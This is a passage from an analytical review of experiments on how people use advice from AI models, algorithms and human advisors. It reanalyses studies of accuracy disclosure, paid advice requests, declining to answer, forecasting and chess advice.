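
The result for the 60% advisor also shows no sign of ambiguity aversion, which should have made participants switch more often when its accuracy was disclosed. Switching fell slightly, from 25% to 23%, although participants may have been just as unsure of their own accuracy as of the AI's.

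### How far expectations explain the switching

Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the overuse of the undisclosed weak advisors entirely to the gap between what people expected of the AI and how it performed. Expectations did matter. In the black-box groups, people who expected one more of the AI's five guesses to be right were about 4 points more likely to switch on any given transcript. (They stated these expectations after deciding, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.)

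However, average expectations do not explain the switching. Participants with the undisclosed 20% advisor expected it to be right 54% of the time and themselves 65%. Under the model, someone with those beliefs ignores the AI with or without disclosure, so there should have been no switching in either condition.

The explanation works better for individual transcripts. Confidence varied widely from one answer to the next. A participant who is 40% sure of an answer has reason to switch to an AI she thinks is right 54% of the time, and to stop switching once she learns it is right 20% of the time. The data fit this reasonably well, since participants were about 3 points more likely to switch for every 10-point drop in confidence. But switching increased gradually as confidence fell, whereas the model predicts a sudden jump once confidence falls below the AI's expected accuracy.

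Even with disclosure, people switched to the 20% advisor on about one answer in seven. Some may have had very little confidence in those answers. Others may have been trying to spot the one guess they knew was right.

### Did disclosure prevent the loss?

The main evidence that disclosure makes people more accurate comes from the 20% advisor. Participants' accuracy fell by 4.6 points without disclosure but by only 0.4 points with it, from 25.5% to 25.1%. (The 2025 revision of the working paper incorrectly describes the 0.4-point loss as a gain.) The difference between the two changes is statistically significant (p = 0.028).

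The final accuracies, however, were almost identical, at 25.5% without disclosure and 25.1% with it. Each group had 91 people and gave 455 answers. The uninformed group went from 137 right answers to 116, and the informed group went from 116 to 114. The reported benefit of disclosure therefore comes from the uninformed group's 21 extra right answers at the start.

Disclosure can't have caused that difference, because both groups gave their first answers before they heard about the AI. The difference probably arose by chance when people were assigned to groups. It still affects the comparison, because a group that starts with more right answers has more of them to lose by following a bad advisor.

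The switch counts suggest a smaller benefit. The uninformed group switched 98 times and the informed group 62 times. If both groups had started at the same 27.8% and switched without knowing which of the AI's guesses were right, they would have lost about 12 right answers for every 100 switches. Making 36 fewer switches would then have preserved about 4 right answers out of 455, or one percentage point, worth 3 cents on the transcript that counted.

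One argument for the larger estimate is that comparing changes is a standard way to allow for unequal starting points. The uninformed group started ahead and, since about four-fifths of the answers never changed, should normally have finished ahead, but it did not. On this view disclosure did help, perhaps by more than a point. But the researchers' test counts each participant's five decisions as separate observations, which overstates the certainty of the result if one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. The p-value of 0.028 is close enough to 0.05 that correcting for this could make the result non-significant.

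The 40% advisor was about as accurate as the participants, who were right 40% and 42% of the time on its transcripts, so always following it would have worked about as well as never following it. Participants could gain or lose much only through which answers they switched, and an overall accuracy figure does not show which ones to switch. Yet final accuracy was 44% with disclosure and 38% without, a difference that just reaches significance (p = 0.049).

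Bhattacharya and colleagues count this as another benefit of disclosure. But the uninformed group lost 10 right answers out of 445 and the informed group gained 10 out of 450, and changes that small could easily be luck. If the effect is real, perhaps people who knew that the AI was usually wrong read its guesses more critically and switched only when the guess made sense to them.

### When people state their expectations first

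The researchers asked people what they expected of the AI at the end because they worried that asking earlier might change how people used it. To check, they ran the experiment again with 181 more people, who answered the question just before seeing the AI's guesses and earned $1.50 if they were right. People in the disclosure groups answered before learning the AI's accuracy. Expectations were much the same, at about three right answers out of five for every advisor.

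More people switched to the worst advisor than in the main experiment: 31% rather than 22% without disclosure, and 23% rather than 14% with it. Switching to the other two advisors hardly changed. Perhaps people who had just said that the AI would get three out of five right felt some pressure to act on that estimate, even after learning that it got only one. This wouldn't explain why switching increased only with the worst advisor.

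As in the main experiment, disclosure reduced switching to the 20% advisor by 7 or 8 points. This time it did not prevent the loss of accuracy, as participants lost 4.7 points without disclosure and 6.7 points with it. With only about 30 people in each group, the 6.7 points amount to 10 right answers, too few to conclude that disclosure did harm. Disclosure reduced switching both times but protected accuracy only once, which is what one would expect if it makes people warier of a bad advisor but improves their accuracy by around one point.

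### Each advisor had its own transcripts

Each advisor came with its own five transcripts, so comparing advisors also means comparing transcripts. Participants' first answers were right 28% of the time on the 20% advisor's set, 41% on the 40% advisor's and 37% on the 60% advisor's. On the 20% advisor's set they did significantly worse than random guessing, so people seem to have misjudged the same games that GPT-4 did.

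This could distort the switch rates. If the same impostors fooled both the participants and the AI, the two would have agreed more often on those transcripts, and participants would have had fewer chances to switch. If participants disagreed with the 20% advisor on 55% of transcripts and with the 60% advisor on 65%, for example, the black-box switch rates of 22% and 25% would become 39% and 38% of disagreements, and the slight preference for the better advisor would disappear. Different disagreement rates could instead have hidden a real preference.

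Recruiting more people would not solve this problem, because each level of accuracy would still have only one set of transcripts. The researchers could have drawn five new transcripts for each participant, with the required number of right and wrong AI guesses. The comparisons between disclosed and undisclosed groups are more reliable, because both groups with a given advisor read the same five transcripts.

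### An advisor better than expected

The 20% and 40% advisors were worse than people expected, and the 60% advisor was about as good as they expected. Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, because no advisor was better than expected, they could not test the model's prediction that disclosure can increase use.

This limits their conclusion that disclosure is less important when an AI is highly capable. Their best advisor was right 60% of the time, and they found that disclosing this made little difference to people who already expected it. An advisor that was right 90% of the time would be a better test. It would be much more accurate than people expected the AI to be or believed they were themselves, so under the model disclosure should lead people to use it much more.

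The averages may also hide some of this effect in the existing data. Individual participants expected the AI to get anywhere from none to all five of its guesses right. Learning that the 60% advisor had got three right was good news for someone who expected one or two and bad news for someone who expected four or five. If the first group switched more and the second switched less, disclosure could have changed many individual decisions while the average switch rate stayed about the same.

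### Advice that nobody had to ask for

Every participant saw the AI's guess for free after committing to an answer of their own. The experiment therefore measures whether people follow advice but doesn't test whether they would ask or pay for it. The difference could be large for a bad advisor. People who switched on one answer in seven when shown the guess might never have looked at it if they had first had to ask an AI they knew was right only 20% of the time. Having to ask might also lead them to ignore a good advisor. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), most people did not ask for a lie-detection algorithm's prediction when it was available on request.

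## Advice that has to be requested

People often have to ask for advice before they can follow it, so they must decide whether to ask based only on what they expect from it. If the advice has a price, a payoff-maximising person asks when the expected gain in accuracy, multiplied by the bonus, exceeds the price.

### A lie detector for five pence

Von Schenk and colleagues had 768 people write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, and offered a £2 bonus for a lie that a later participant believed. They used the statements to train an algorithm that was right 67% of the time. It flagged 81% of the lies as lies, but also 47% of the true statements.

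Another 2,040 people, the judges, each read one statement and decided whether it was true. They knew that half the statements were lies. A correct verdict earned 50p, and an accusation put the author's bonus at risk. The researchers randomly assigned 510 judges to each of four treatments:

- Baseline: judges had no algorithm.
- Forced: judges saw the algorithm's prediction for free, without asking.
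- Choice: judges could buy the prediction for 5p.
- Blocked: judges could try to buy it, but then learned that it was unavailable and got their 5p back.

The Blocked treatment identifies the people who would ask for advice without letting the advice affect them. Judges with access to the algorithm read that it performed better than humans on average, but Bhattacharya and colleagues note that the judges did not learn the 67% figure.

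At these prices, a judge who expects the prediction to raise her chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points should request it. Baseline judges were right 46% of the time, so following the algorithm would have raised the average judge's accuracy by about 20 percentage points, worth about 10p, for a fee of 5p. Only 31% of judges requested the prediction in the Choice treatment and 32% in the Blocked treatment.

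Von Schenk and colleagues interpret the low demand as algorithm aversion. But the experiment can't show that judges would have preferred a human's opinion, because they couldn't buy one for the same 5p. The phrase "better than humans" also leaves the size of the improvement unclear. A judge who expected to be right 50% of the time alone and 55% with the algorithm was sensible not to pay for its advice.

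The judges who paid for advice roughly broke even. They were right 58% of the time, compared with 49% for judges in the Blocked treatment who asked for advice but didn't receive it. That nine-point difference is worth just under 5p. With only about 160 judges asking for advice in each treatment, the true gain could easily have been twice that or close to zero.

### Which beliefs went with asking

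At the end, judges rated the algorithm. Rating it one standard deviation higher relative to the average human went with a 6 percentage point higher chance of having asked for its advice. When judges compared it with themselves, the difference was 5 points. Judges who expected more false accusations were less likely to have asked. Judges' estimates of the algorithm's overall accuracy were not detectably related to whether they asked.

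The payoff rule explains part of this, because asking should depend on the gap between the algorithm's believed accuracy and the judge's own accuracy. Von Schenk and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that judges who rated the algorithm as accurate also believed they could beat it. They base this on a positive correlation between judges' estimates of the algorithm's accuracy and their comparisons of the algorithm with themselves. But on the comparison scale they describe, higher numbers mean that the algorithm is better, so the correlation means that judges who rated the algorithm as accurate tended to think it would beat them. It remains unclear why their accuracy estimates did not predict asking.

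The timing of the questions may partly explain this. Judges answered them after learning whether their verdict was right, so someone who had just been misled by a wrong prediction may have rated the algorithm lower.

### People who ask are not typical

In the Choice treatment, a third of judges bought the algorithm's prediction, and they gave the same verdict as the algorithm 88% of the time. In the Forced treatment, where everyone saw the prediction, the figure was 57%. The 88% figure alone might suggest that people trust lie-detection algorithms almost completely, but it leaves out the two-thirds of judges who chose not to see the prediction.

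People who expect little from an advisor don't ask for advice, so researchers have a selection problem if they measure how often advice is followed only among people who asked for it.

Even the 57% overstates the algorithm's influence. Judges gave only one verdict each, so the figure measures how often they agreed with the algorithm, not how often they switched to its verdict. Baseline judges said "true" 81% of the time, and the algorithm classified statements as true 36% of the time. If these verdicts were unrelated, they would have matched on about 41% of statements without any influence.

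The Forced treatment included both people who would have asked and people who would not. If the 31% who would have asked followed the free prediction as often as the buyers did (88%), the rest must have agreed with it about 43% of the time, barely above 41%, to produce the overall 57%. Von Schenk and colleagues did a similar calculation with accusation rates and concluded that people who would not have asked ignored the prediction completely.

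The accuracy figures don't fit this so well. Judges were right 56% of the time in the Forced treatment and 51% of the time in the Choice treatment. If the people who would never have asked for the algorithm's prediction had ignored it, showing it to everyone should have helped no more than selling it to those willing to buy it. The gap is small enough to be chance, but some of those people may have learned something from the prediction.

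The calculation also assumes that paying for advice does not make people more likely to follow it. It might, because people who ignore a prediction they bought have to admit they wasted 5p. If the would-be buyers in the Forced treatment had followed the free prediction only 65% of the time, the others would have agreed with it 53% of the time, well above 41%. Von Schenk and colleagues raise a related possibility, that a free algorithm would attract more users who followed it less. An experimenter could test whether paying makes people follow advice by recording who wants to buy the prediction and then refunding some of the buyers before they see it.

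Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, show how selection can mislead. In their first study, 200 Americans planned four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat, and could click a button for free advice written by GPT-4. They asked for it 81% of the time, and were more likely to ask when they were confident in the AI and less likely when they were confident in themselves.

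After writing their plans, those who had asked for the AI's advice were less confident in their own planning than those who had declined it, even after adjusting for their earlier confidence. The advice itself does not seem to have caused this difference. In a second study, with 300 people, the researchers decided at random who received the advice, and receiving it made people more confident in themselves.

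### More accusations

The algorithm made people more likely to accuse someone of lying. Baseline judges accused 19% of authors, although they knew that half the statements were lies. The rate was 30% in the Forced treatment and 32% in the Choice treatment, where almost all of the increase came from judges who bought the algorithm's advice. These judges accused 58% of authors, compared with 20% among those who did not buy it.

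Any greater tendency of buyers to accuse would account for only a small part of the jump to 58%. In the Blocked treatment, where nobody saw a prediction, participants who had asked for one accused 28% of authors, and the rest accused 21%. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that askers are not inherently more prone to accuse. The gap falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), so a modest difference may well exist.

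In the Forced treatment, judges went along with 87% of "true" predictions but only 40% of "lie" predictions. Among buyers the figures were 94% and 85%. Some judges who rejected a "lie" prediction may have believed it and still not wanted to cost a stranger money. A low rate of following on a task like this is therefore weaker evidence of distrust than it would be in stock forecasting, where nobody else loses. (The guilt that judges said they would feel over a false accusation did not predict whether they asked.)

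### Free advice and "I don't know"

Von Schenk's judges had to give a verdict. In most real situations people can also decline to answer, which is sensible when a mistake would have serious consequences. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how being able to consult an AI for free affects people's willingness to decline.

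The researchers asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the football team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always leave a question blank or say they did not know. The researchers chose questions that their AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, though some larger models got most of them right. They did not disclose the model's accuracy, so this was a black-box condition with a very inaccurate advisor.

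The researchers ran five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. In Study 1a, participants in the AI group could send each question to the live model. It failed to reply to about one request in ten, so in Study 1b and all later studies the researchers showed one of three stored answers instead. In Study 2, half the participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The researchers also asked participants how confident they were in each answer. In Study 3, they dropped the confidence question, which might have encouraged guessing, and reminded people of the payments on every question. In Study 4, they displayed the AI's answer automatically.

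| Study | Money at stake | "Don't know", no AI | "Don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI | Requests out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% | 5.4 |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% | 4.9 |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% | 5.3 |
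| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% | 4.5 |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% | shown to all |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% | shown to all |

People who could consult an AI almost never said "I don't know", and they got far fewer answers right than people who couldn't. Selection does not distort these comparisons, because the researchers assigned access at random and counted everyone who had it, including those who never asked the AI.

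In Study 3, where people played for money, the mistakes would have lost participants without the AI about 3 cents over the six questions under the payment rule, and those with the AI about 36 cents. Anyone could have avoided a loss by declining every question.

### Was it a mistake to answer?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the disappearance of "I don't know" can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants didn't know that, and evidently expected the advice to be right. In Study 2, those with money at stake and access to the AI were on average 74% confident in their answers. Under the payment rule, answering increased expected earnings whenever the chance of being right was above 50%, so given what they believed, they were right to answer nearly everything.

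Their error was in the belief. Without AI or money, average confidence was 30% and people were right 28% of the time, so as a group they had a very good idea of how little they knew. With the AI, confidence rose to 76% and accuracy fell to 10%. People could hardly be expected to guess that the researchers had picked questions to make the AI fail, but these results suggest they barely considered the possibility.

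Marcoccia and colleagues point out that people also gave up answers they would otherwise have got right. Without money at stake, people gave nearly two-thirds fewer right answers of their own when the AI was available. Some of these would have been lucky guesses, and it is reasonable to replace a guess with the answer of an advisor one trusts. Replacing a remembered answer is harder to defend, but the study's data don't distinguish guesses from remembered answers.

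They don't show whether "I don't know" would disappear to the same extent if the AI were usually right. The payoff rule predicts that it would without disclosure, at least until people could find out how good the AI was. Disclosure should bring "I don't know" back, because someone who read that the AI got nine in ten of these questions wrong would have little reason to ask it and good reason to decline the questions she couldn't answer herself.

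### Paying for accuracy changed both asking and following

When money was at stake, participants asked the AI about fewer questions. Requests fell from 5.4 to 4.9 out of six in Study 2, and from 5.3 to 4.5 in Study 3. This is slightly odd, because asking was free and a useful answer could now earn them money. Perhaps the money made them try to remember the film first and ask only when they couldn't.

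They also got more answers right, by 7 percentage points in Study 2 and 5 or 6 in Study 3. This may be because they asked the AI less, or because they asked and then overrode it. The researchers did not report how often people adopted an answer they had requested, so we can't tell which from these two studies. In Study 3, people skipped the AI on about 12% more of the questions when paid. That explains about 2 points of the gain if they did no better on those questions than the average person without AI, but it could explain the whole gain if they skipped the AI mainly when they knew the answer.

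In Study 4, all participants saw the advice whether or not they wanted it. Payment still raised accuracy, from 7% to 14%, and it can only have done so by making people override the advice. So payment can change whether people follow advice even when they don't have to request it.

Participants still rarely overrode the AI. Two of the AI's 18 stored answers, a green turtle and a white football kit, match the researchers' list of acceptable answers, so someone who copied the AI every time would have scored about 11%. In the three studies that reported accuracy, participants who played for no reward scored between 7% and 11%, about what near-total copying would produce.

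Having to ask made little difference to how often people declined to answer. "Don't know" rates with the AI were 2% and 8% in Study 3 and 1% and 7% in Study 4. When people ask for advice on nearly every question, those who ask are nearly the whole group, so selection can have little effect. In the lie-detection experiment, where only a third asked, selection could change the results completely. The 5p fee may explain much of the difference in how often people asked, although the tasks also differed, and lie-detection judges could always rely on their own verdicts.

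### Two places where disclosure could act

Researchers have separated the two decisions for some time. Sutherland, Harteveld and Young (2016), in *Effects of the Advisor and Environment*, studied both requesting automated advice and complying with it. There is some evidence that the decisions respond to different things. In Colombatto and colleagues' first study, people who found the AI more helpful for planning asked for its advice more often, but did not copy it more closely once they had it. People who used AI more in daily life copied it more closely but did not ask more often. (Confidence in the AI just before each task predicted both.)

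Disclosing an advisor's accuracy could therefore change whether people ask for advice, whether they follow it, or both, and the effects can be hard to tell apart. Suppose that without disclosure, 30 people in 100 ask an advisor and 27 of them follow its advice. When people are told that the advisor is right 67% of the time, 60 ask and 48 of them follow. More people now follow the advice, but the share of askers who do so has fallen from 90% to 80%, because disclosure led people who were less sure about the advisor to ask. An experimenter who looked only at that share would conclude that disclosure had reduced trust.

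An experimenter could separate the effects by disclosing the advisor's accuracy to some people before they decide whether to ask and to others only afterwards, then showing the advice to a random selection of both askers and non-askers. None of these experiments used this design. Von Schenk and colleagues and Marcoccia and colleagues let people ask but did not disclose the advisor's accuracy, while Bhattacharya and colleagues disclosed it but gave everyone the advice. The experiments therefore don't show how many more judges would have paid 5p if they had read that the algorithm was right 67% of the time.

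## Stated accuracy and knowledge of one's own skill

The payoff rule compares the advisor's accuracy with the participant's own, but Bhattacharya and colleagues disclosed only the advisor's. Tse and colleagues designed their stock-forecasting experiment partly to test how people behave when they know both. They told every student the algorithm's average error and let some students find out their own.

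### Six groups of forecasters

The 288 students played financial advisors whose company had built a forecasting algorithm. The researchers gave about half of them an algorithm designed to do better than people, with a stated error of 4.9%, and the rest one designed to do worse than people, with a stated error of 18.4%.

Each half contained three groups. The first went straight to the twenty graphs that could earn them money. The second began by forecasting ten practice graphs and then saw how far off their forecasts were. The third did the same but also saw the algorithm's errors on those graphs. Students' practice forecasts were off by about 8% on average, so they could see that they were worse than the good algorithm and much better than the bad one.

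Mean shift rates in the forced-choice round and the free-adjustment round were:

| Algorithm's stated error | Practice | Choose one forecast | Adjust freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | None | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 4.9% | Saw own errors | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 4.9% | Saw own and algorithm's errors | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| 18.4% | None | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 18.4% | Saw own errors | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 18.4% | Saw own and algorithm's errors | 0.28 | 0.17 |

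Without practice, the stated error made little difference. Students shifted 0.15 more towards the good algorithm than the bad one when they had to choose, and 0.05 more when they could adjust freely, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Among students who had seen their own errors, the same stated errors produced gaps of 0.28 and 0.26, about twice and more than five times as large.

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. It found that people moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, and 48% when it suggested high quality. This 16-percentage-point gap is close to the larger of the two gaps for students without practice.

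All six groups knew the algorithm's average error, so the experiment has no black-box condition and can't show what students would have done without that figure. It shows only how much the figure mattered to students who had something to compare it with and to those who didn't.

### A number with nothing to compare it to

After each set of ten graphs, students rated the accuracy of their own forecasts against the algorithm's on a scale from −5 (much less accurate) to 5 (much more accurate). In the forced-choice task, those without practice gave average ratings of −1.0 against the good algorithm and −0.7 against the bad one. This difference was not significant, even though the error figure students had read for the bad algorithm was almost four times the figure for the good one.

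Students who hadn't practised submitted the bad algorithm's forecast on nearly half the graphs, even though a forecast that misses by 18.4% earns 16 points out of a possible 200. That makes sense only if they expected their own forecasts to miss by even more on those graphs. Perhaps a few did, but more likely they didn't know whether 18.4% was a large error for a 30-day forecast. The graphs did give them some idea, because they showed a year of price movements.

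After practice, the average rating against the bad algorithm rose to 1.2, and use of the algorithm fell by more than half, which is the direction the payoff rule predicts.

Tse and colleagues expected students to use the good algorithm more once they learned that it beat them, but students used it less. The shift rate fell from 0.62 to 0.48 in the forced-choice task. With free adjustment, the fall from 0.52 to 0.44 was not significant, although the paper's abstract reports lower reliance after practice for both algorithms. Tse and colleagues suggest that students without practice expected to miss by more than 8%, so those who practised found that they did better than they had expected. This fits the ratings, in which students who practised placed themselves slightly closer to the good algorithm. Among those students, the ones who had done badly in practice also used the algorithm more.

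Good news about a student's own accuracy should affect her choice only if it changes whether she or the algorithm forecasts better. A student who learns that her error is 8% rather than, say, 12% still does worse than an algorithm with a 4.9% error. After practice, the group's average rating was still slightly below zero, meaning they thought the algorithm was better, yet they kept their own forecasts on more than half the graphs. Some of this may be sensible, because a student can have an unusually good idea about one stock. Tse and colleagues call the students' preference for their own forecasts algorithm aversion, but they had no human advisor with a 4.9% error for comparison, so it could equally be reluctance to take anyone's advice.

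The role-play does not seem to have caused these results. When the researchers ran the experiment again without telling students that they were financial advisors or that their company had built the algorithm, shift rates differed significantly from the original in only one group, which relied more on the algorithm.

### How far they should have moved

When students had to choose one forecast, the best policy for someone with no special insight into particular stocks was to take the good algorithm's forecast every time and the bad one's never. Free adjustment is more complicated, because averaging two forecasts can cancel some of their errors. Suppose a student typically misses by an amount a and the algorithm by an amount b, neither is biased, and their errors are unrelated. The best shift rate is then

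a² / (a² + b²)

With a = 8, this comes to 0.73 when b = 4.9 and 0.16 when b = 18.4. On these assumptions, students who had practised moved too little towards the good algorithm (0.44) but almost exactly the right distance towards the bad one (0.17).

The students still made their forecasts significantly worse by moving towards the bad algorithm's, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong. The most doubtful is that the student's errors are unrelated to the algorithm's. If a company announces terrible results after the graph ends, both will forecast too high. The more their errors overlap, the less there is to gain from averaging. Once the correlation reaches a/b, here 0.43, the best weight for the bad algorithm is zero. For the good algorithm, a higher correlation raises the best weight, and at 0.61 the student should adopt its forecast outright. An average of 0.17 can also include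 students who moved all the way on a few graphs, which adds more error than moving slightly on all of them.

In the forced-choice task, students who had practiced and seen only their own errors missed by 6.6% on their first forecasts and by 7.8% on their final ones, which they made after seeing the bad algorithm's forecasts. The extra error cost them about 75 yen on the graph that counted for payment. Among students who had not practiced, seeing the bad algorithm's forecasts raised the error from 8.2% to 10.3%, which cost them about 125 yen. Practice therefore reduced the loss but did not eliminate it, even though the students who had practiced knew that the algorithm's errors were more than twice as large as their own.

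The good algorithm improved practised students' forecasts by 0.6 or 0.7 percentage points, worth about 40 yen. Tse and colleagues conclude that students relied on it enough, because using it more would not have made their forecasts significantly better. In the group that saw both sets of practice errors, the final forecasts were off by 5.8%, an error the researchers could not distinguish from the algorithm's own on those graphs. Students did lose little money, but the result is weaker evidence that they chose well, because an experiment with about 50 people in each group could easily miss a difference of half a percentage point.

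The stated errors came from a much larger test set and were also a poor guide to the algorithms' errors on these graphs. On the practice graphs, the good algorithm missed by 5.9% and the bad one by only 10.1%. Students who saw these errors chose the bad algorithm's forecast more often than those who saw only their own errors (28% against 20%).

### A rule that was right 70% of the time

In *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) showed people three grades from a student's report card and asked whether the student had graduated with honours. They also gave people a rule and told them it was right 70% of the time: answer yes if the student has at least two A's, and otherwise no. One group also read that most people cannot beat 70% and that those who try do a lot worse.

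Most people overrode the rule on some cards anyway, and scored lower than if they had applied it to every card. In a yes-or-no task, overriding the rule means giving the opposite answer, which is right only 30% of the time unless the person can tell which cards are the exceptions. Someone who follows the rule on 70% of the cards and overrides it on the rest, chosen at random, will be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

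People who were told the right answer after each card departed from the rule more than those who weren't told, perhaps because they saw the rule fail and looked for a pattern in the failures. Paying people for good performance also made them use the rule less and get fewer answers right.

Payment had the opposite effect on accuracy in Marcoccia and colleagues' film experiments, but it may have changed behaviour in the same way, by making people override the advisor more often. That would improve accuracy when the advisor is nearly always wrong and reduce it when people are unlikely to do better than a simple rule.

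In a second experiment, about baseball, Arkes and colleagues found that people who knew a lot about the sport used the rule less than people who knew a moderate amount. The experts were more confident and less accurate. Logg and colleagues similarly found that professionals who make forecasts as part of their job moved less towards an algorithm's advice than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

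Expertise should reduce use of an advisor if it makes people better at the task, but in these two studies it raised confidence more than accuracy. The people judging report cards, who knew the rule's accuracy but had only an impression of their own, may have had a milder form of the same problem, since most were probably used to thinking about grades.

### Overconfidence and the taste for control

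People might reject a better advisor's answer because they wrongly believe their own is more likely to be right, in which case they are trying to maximise their payoff and failing. They might also know that the advisor is better but prefer to decide for themselves. They are then giving up money for something they value, which is not obviously a mistake.

The best evidence on overconfidence among these studies comes from *Knowing About Knowing*, in which 249 people answered multiple-choice logic questions with help from an AI. Those who overestimated their own scores relied on the AI too little. Some participants also took a tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained their mistakes. The tutorial made people's estimates of their own performance more accurate, but it didn't reliably improve their use of the AI. Afterwards, overestimators relied on the AI somewhat more appropriately,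 though the improvement was not statistically significant. Underestimators did significantly worse, both in when they relied on the AI and in their final answers.

The result for underestimators resembles the one for stock forecasts. If people who haven't tried a task expect to be bad at it, learning that they are mediocre will make them keep more of their own answers. When the advisor is better than they are, they lose the benefit they had been getting from relying on it, even though they relied on it because they underrated themselves. Telling people how skilled they are can therefore make them use advice more if they had overrated themselves, or less if they had underrated themselves. In the lie-detection experiment, where people greatly overrated themselves, it should have made them follow the 60% advisor more.

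The standard experiment on control is in *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014). Each participant chose between two bets. One paid if they answered a quiz question correctly, and the other paid if a partner answered a different question correctly. The researchers separately asked participants how likely each correct answer was, so they could work out which bet each participant should have preferred given their own beliefs, even if those beliefs were wrong.

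Given those beliefs, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money, but they did so 64.9% of the time. Owens and colleagues estimate that the average participant would give up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings from the bet to keep control of it. In a 2012 working paper, they also compared participants with payoff-maximisers whose beliefs were accurate. Overconfidence explained some of the excess betting on oneself, but only a preference for control could explain about a third of it.

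This method works because it accounts for overconfidence first. Suppose two people both reject an advisor that they know is right 70% of the time. One says she is 80% sure of her own answer, and the other says she is 60% sure. The first is acting on her beliefs, and if she is wrong about her accuracy, she is overconfident. The second is giving up ten percentage points of expected accuracy for no financial reason. If both then learn that they are right 65% of the time on such questions, the first should start following the advisor, while the second may well continue to reject it.

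The method relies on people reporting their beliefs accurately. Someone who feels 75% sure but modestly says 60% will look as if she is paying for control. Random errors in the reports could also explain some of the gap between the predicted and actual shares of bets on oneself, because they would pull the predicted share towards 50%, away from the actual 64.9%.

### Is the taste for control large enough?

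A premium of 8% to 15% is too small to explain most of the unused advice in these experiments. A person with that premium who expects to be right 60% of the time would reject an advisor that was right 64% of the time, but would follow it once its accuracy reached somewhere between 65% and 71%, depending on the exact premium. In the stock-forecasting task, a student whose forecast is off by 8% can expect roughly 120 points, compared with 151 from the good algorithm. By keeping her own forecast, she gives up about a fifth of the algorithm's expected earnings, which is more than the average participant in the quiz experiment was willing to give up.

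The quiz may also overstate how much control matters when people take advice. Participants who bet on a partner had no further influence over the result, whereas someone who sees an algorithm's forecast still decides what to submit and can reject the next forecast. But that person has already produced an answer and may have grown attached to it, while quiz participants chose a bet before answering anything.

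### Chess players who ignored a master

Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, tested people who had unusually good information about their own skill. They recruited 102 players at chess tournaments in Lebanon in the summer of 2023. Serious players have an Elo rating, a number based on their results against other rated players. The 54 rated players in the sample averaged 1,490.

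The players judged 20 positions from past chess games. For each, they chose which side was ahead and whether its advantage was slight or large. They then saw an adviser's answers and had four minutes to revise ten of their own. One randomly chosen answer earned $10 if it was right. The advisers were human, because chess players already treat computer analysis as the gold standard, and the researchers used it to define the right answers.

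One adviser was an International Master rated 2,335, who got 75% of the positions right. The other was a casual player with no rating, who got 15% right, worse than random guessing. About half the participants knew which adviser they had, while the rest knew only that each was equally likely. Identifying the adviser is close to quality disclosure, but it told participants the adviser's rating (or lack of one) and not the percentage of positions the adviser got right.

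When a player and the adviser disagreed, they responded as follows:

| Player's rating | Adviser | Kept own answer | Adopted adviser's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half | Known master | 47% | 39% |
| Lower half | Known casual player | 79% | 14% |
| Lower half | Not known | 64% | 27% |
| Upper half | Known master | 53% | 43% |
| Upper half | Known casual player | 84% | 10% |
| Upper half | Not known | 80% | 15% |

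Players who knew who their adviser was adopted the master's answers three or four times as often as the casual player's. Those who did not know showed no sign that they could tell the good advice from the bad.

Even so, players who knew the advice came from a master took it only about two times in five when they disagreed with it. Bouacida and colleagues compared players' results with what they could have scored by following whichever source was more accurate on average. Across both treatments, the stronger half of players fell 22 percentage points short of that benchmark with the master's advice, and the weaker half fell 30 points short, which amounts to $2.20 and $3 on the answer that counted. Both groups improved by 9.6 points, although the weaker half had much more to gain.

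Some of the weaker players compromised. In 12% of their disagreements with the known master, they moved closer to the master's answer without adopting it. Compromising is reasonable for a numerical estimate, but here only the exact answer paid, and these players submitted one that neither they nor a much stronger player had thought was right.

Someone rated 1,490 knows that she would almost always lose to someone rated 2,335, so it is hard to blame her reluctance to follow a master on ignorance of relative skill. Bouacida and colleagues argue that weaker players' lack of self-knowledge therefore cannot explain the result. This seems too strong, because ratings measure who wins games, not how often either player will judge a given position correctly. A player can accept that the master is better overall and still feel sure about the position in front of her. If she thinks that she is right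 60% of the time and the master 65%, a slight preference for control is enough to make her keep her answer. If she knew the true figures, she would see that keeping it meant giving up about half of her expected earnings.

The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate overconfidence from a preference for control. They measured players' general desire for control with a standard psychological questionnaire and found no link with how often players kept their answers. That is some evidence against the control explanation, though wanting to be in charge of one's life may have little to do with wanting to be right about a chess position. They didn't ask players how confident they were in each answer, the information Owens and colleagues used to tell the two apart.

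Players had also just spent eight minutes working out their answers. Bouacida and colleagues suggest that this may have anchored them to those answers, so that they needed a positive reason to change. This inertia would affect even people who were neither overconfident nor especially keen on control.

### When people know both accuracies

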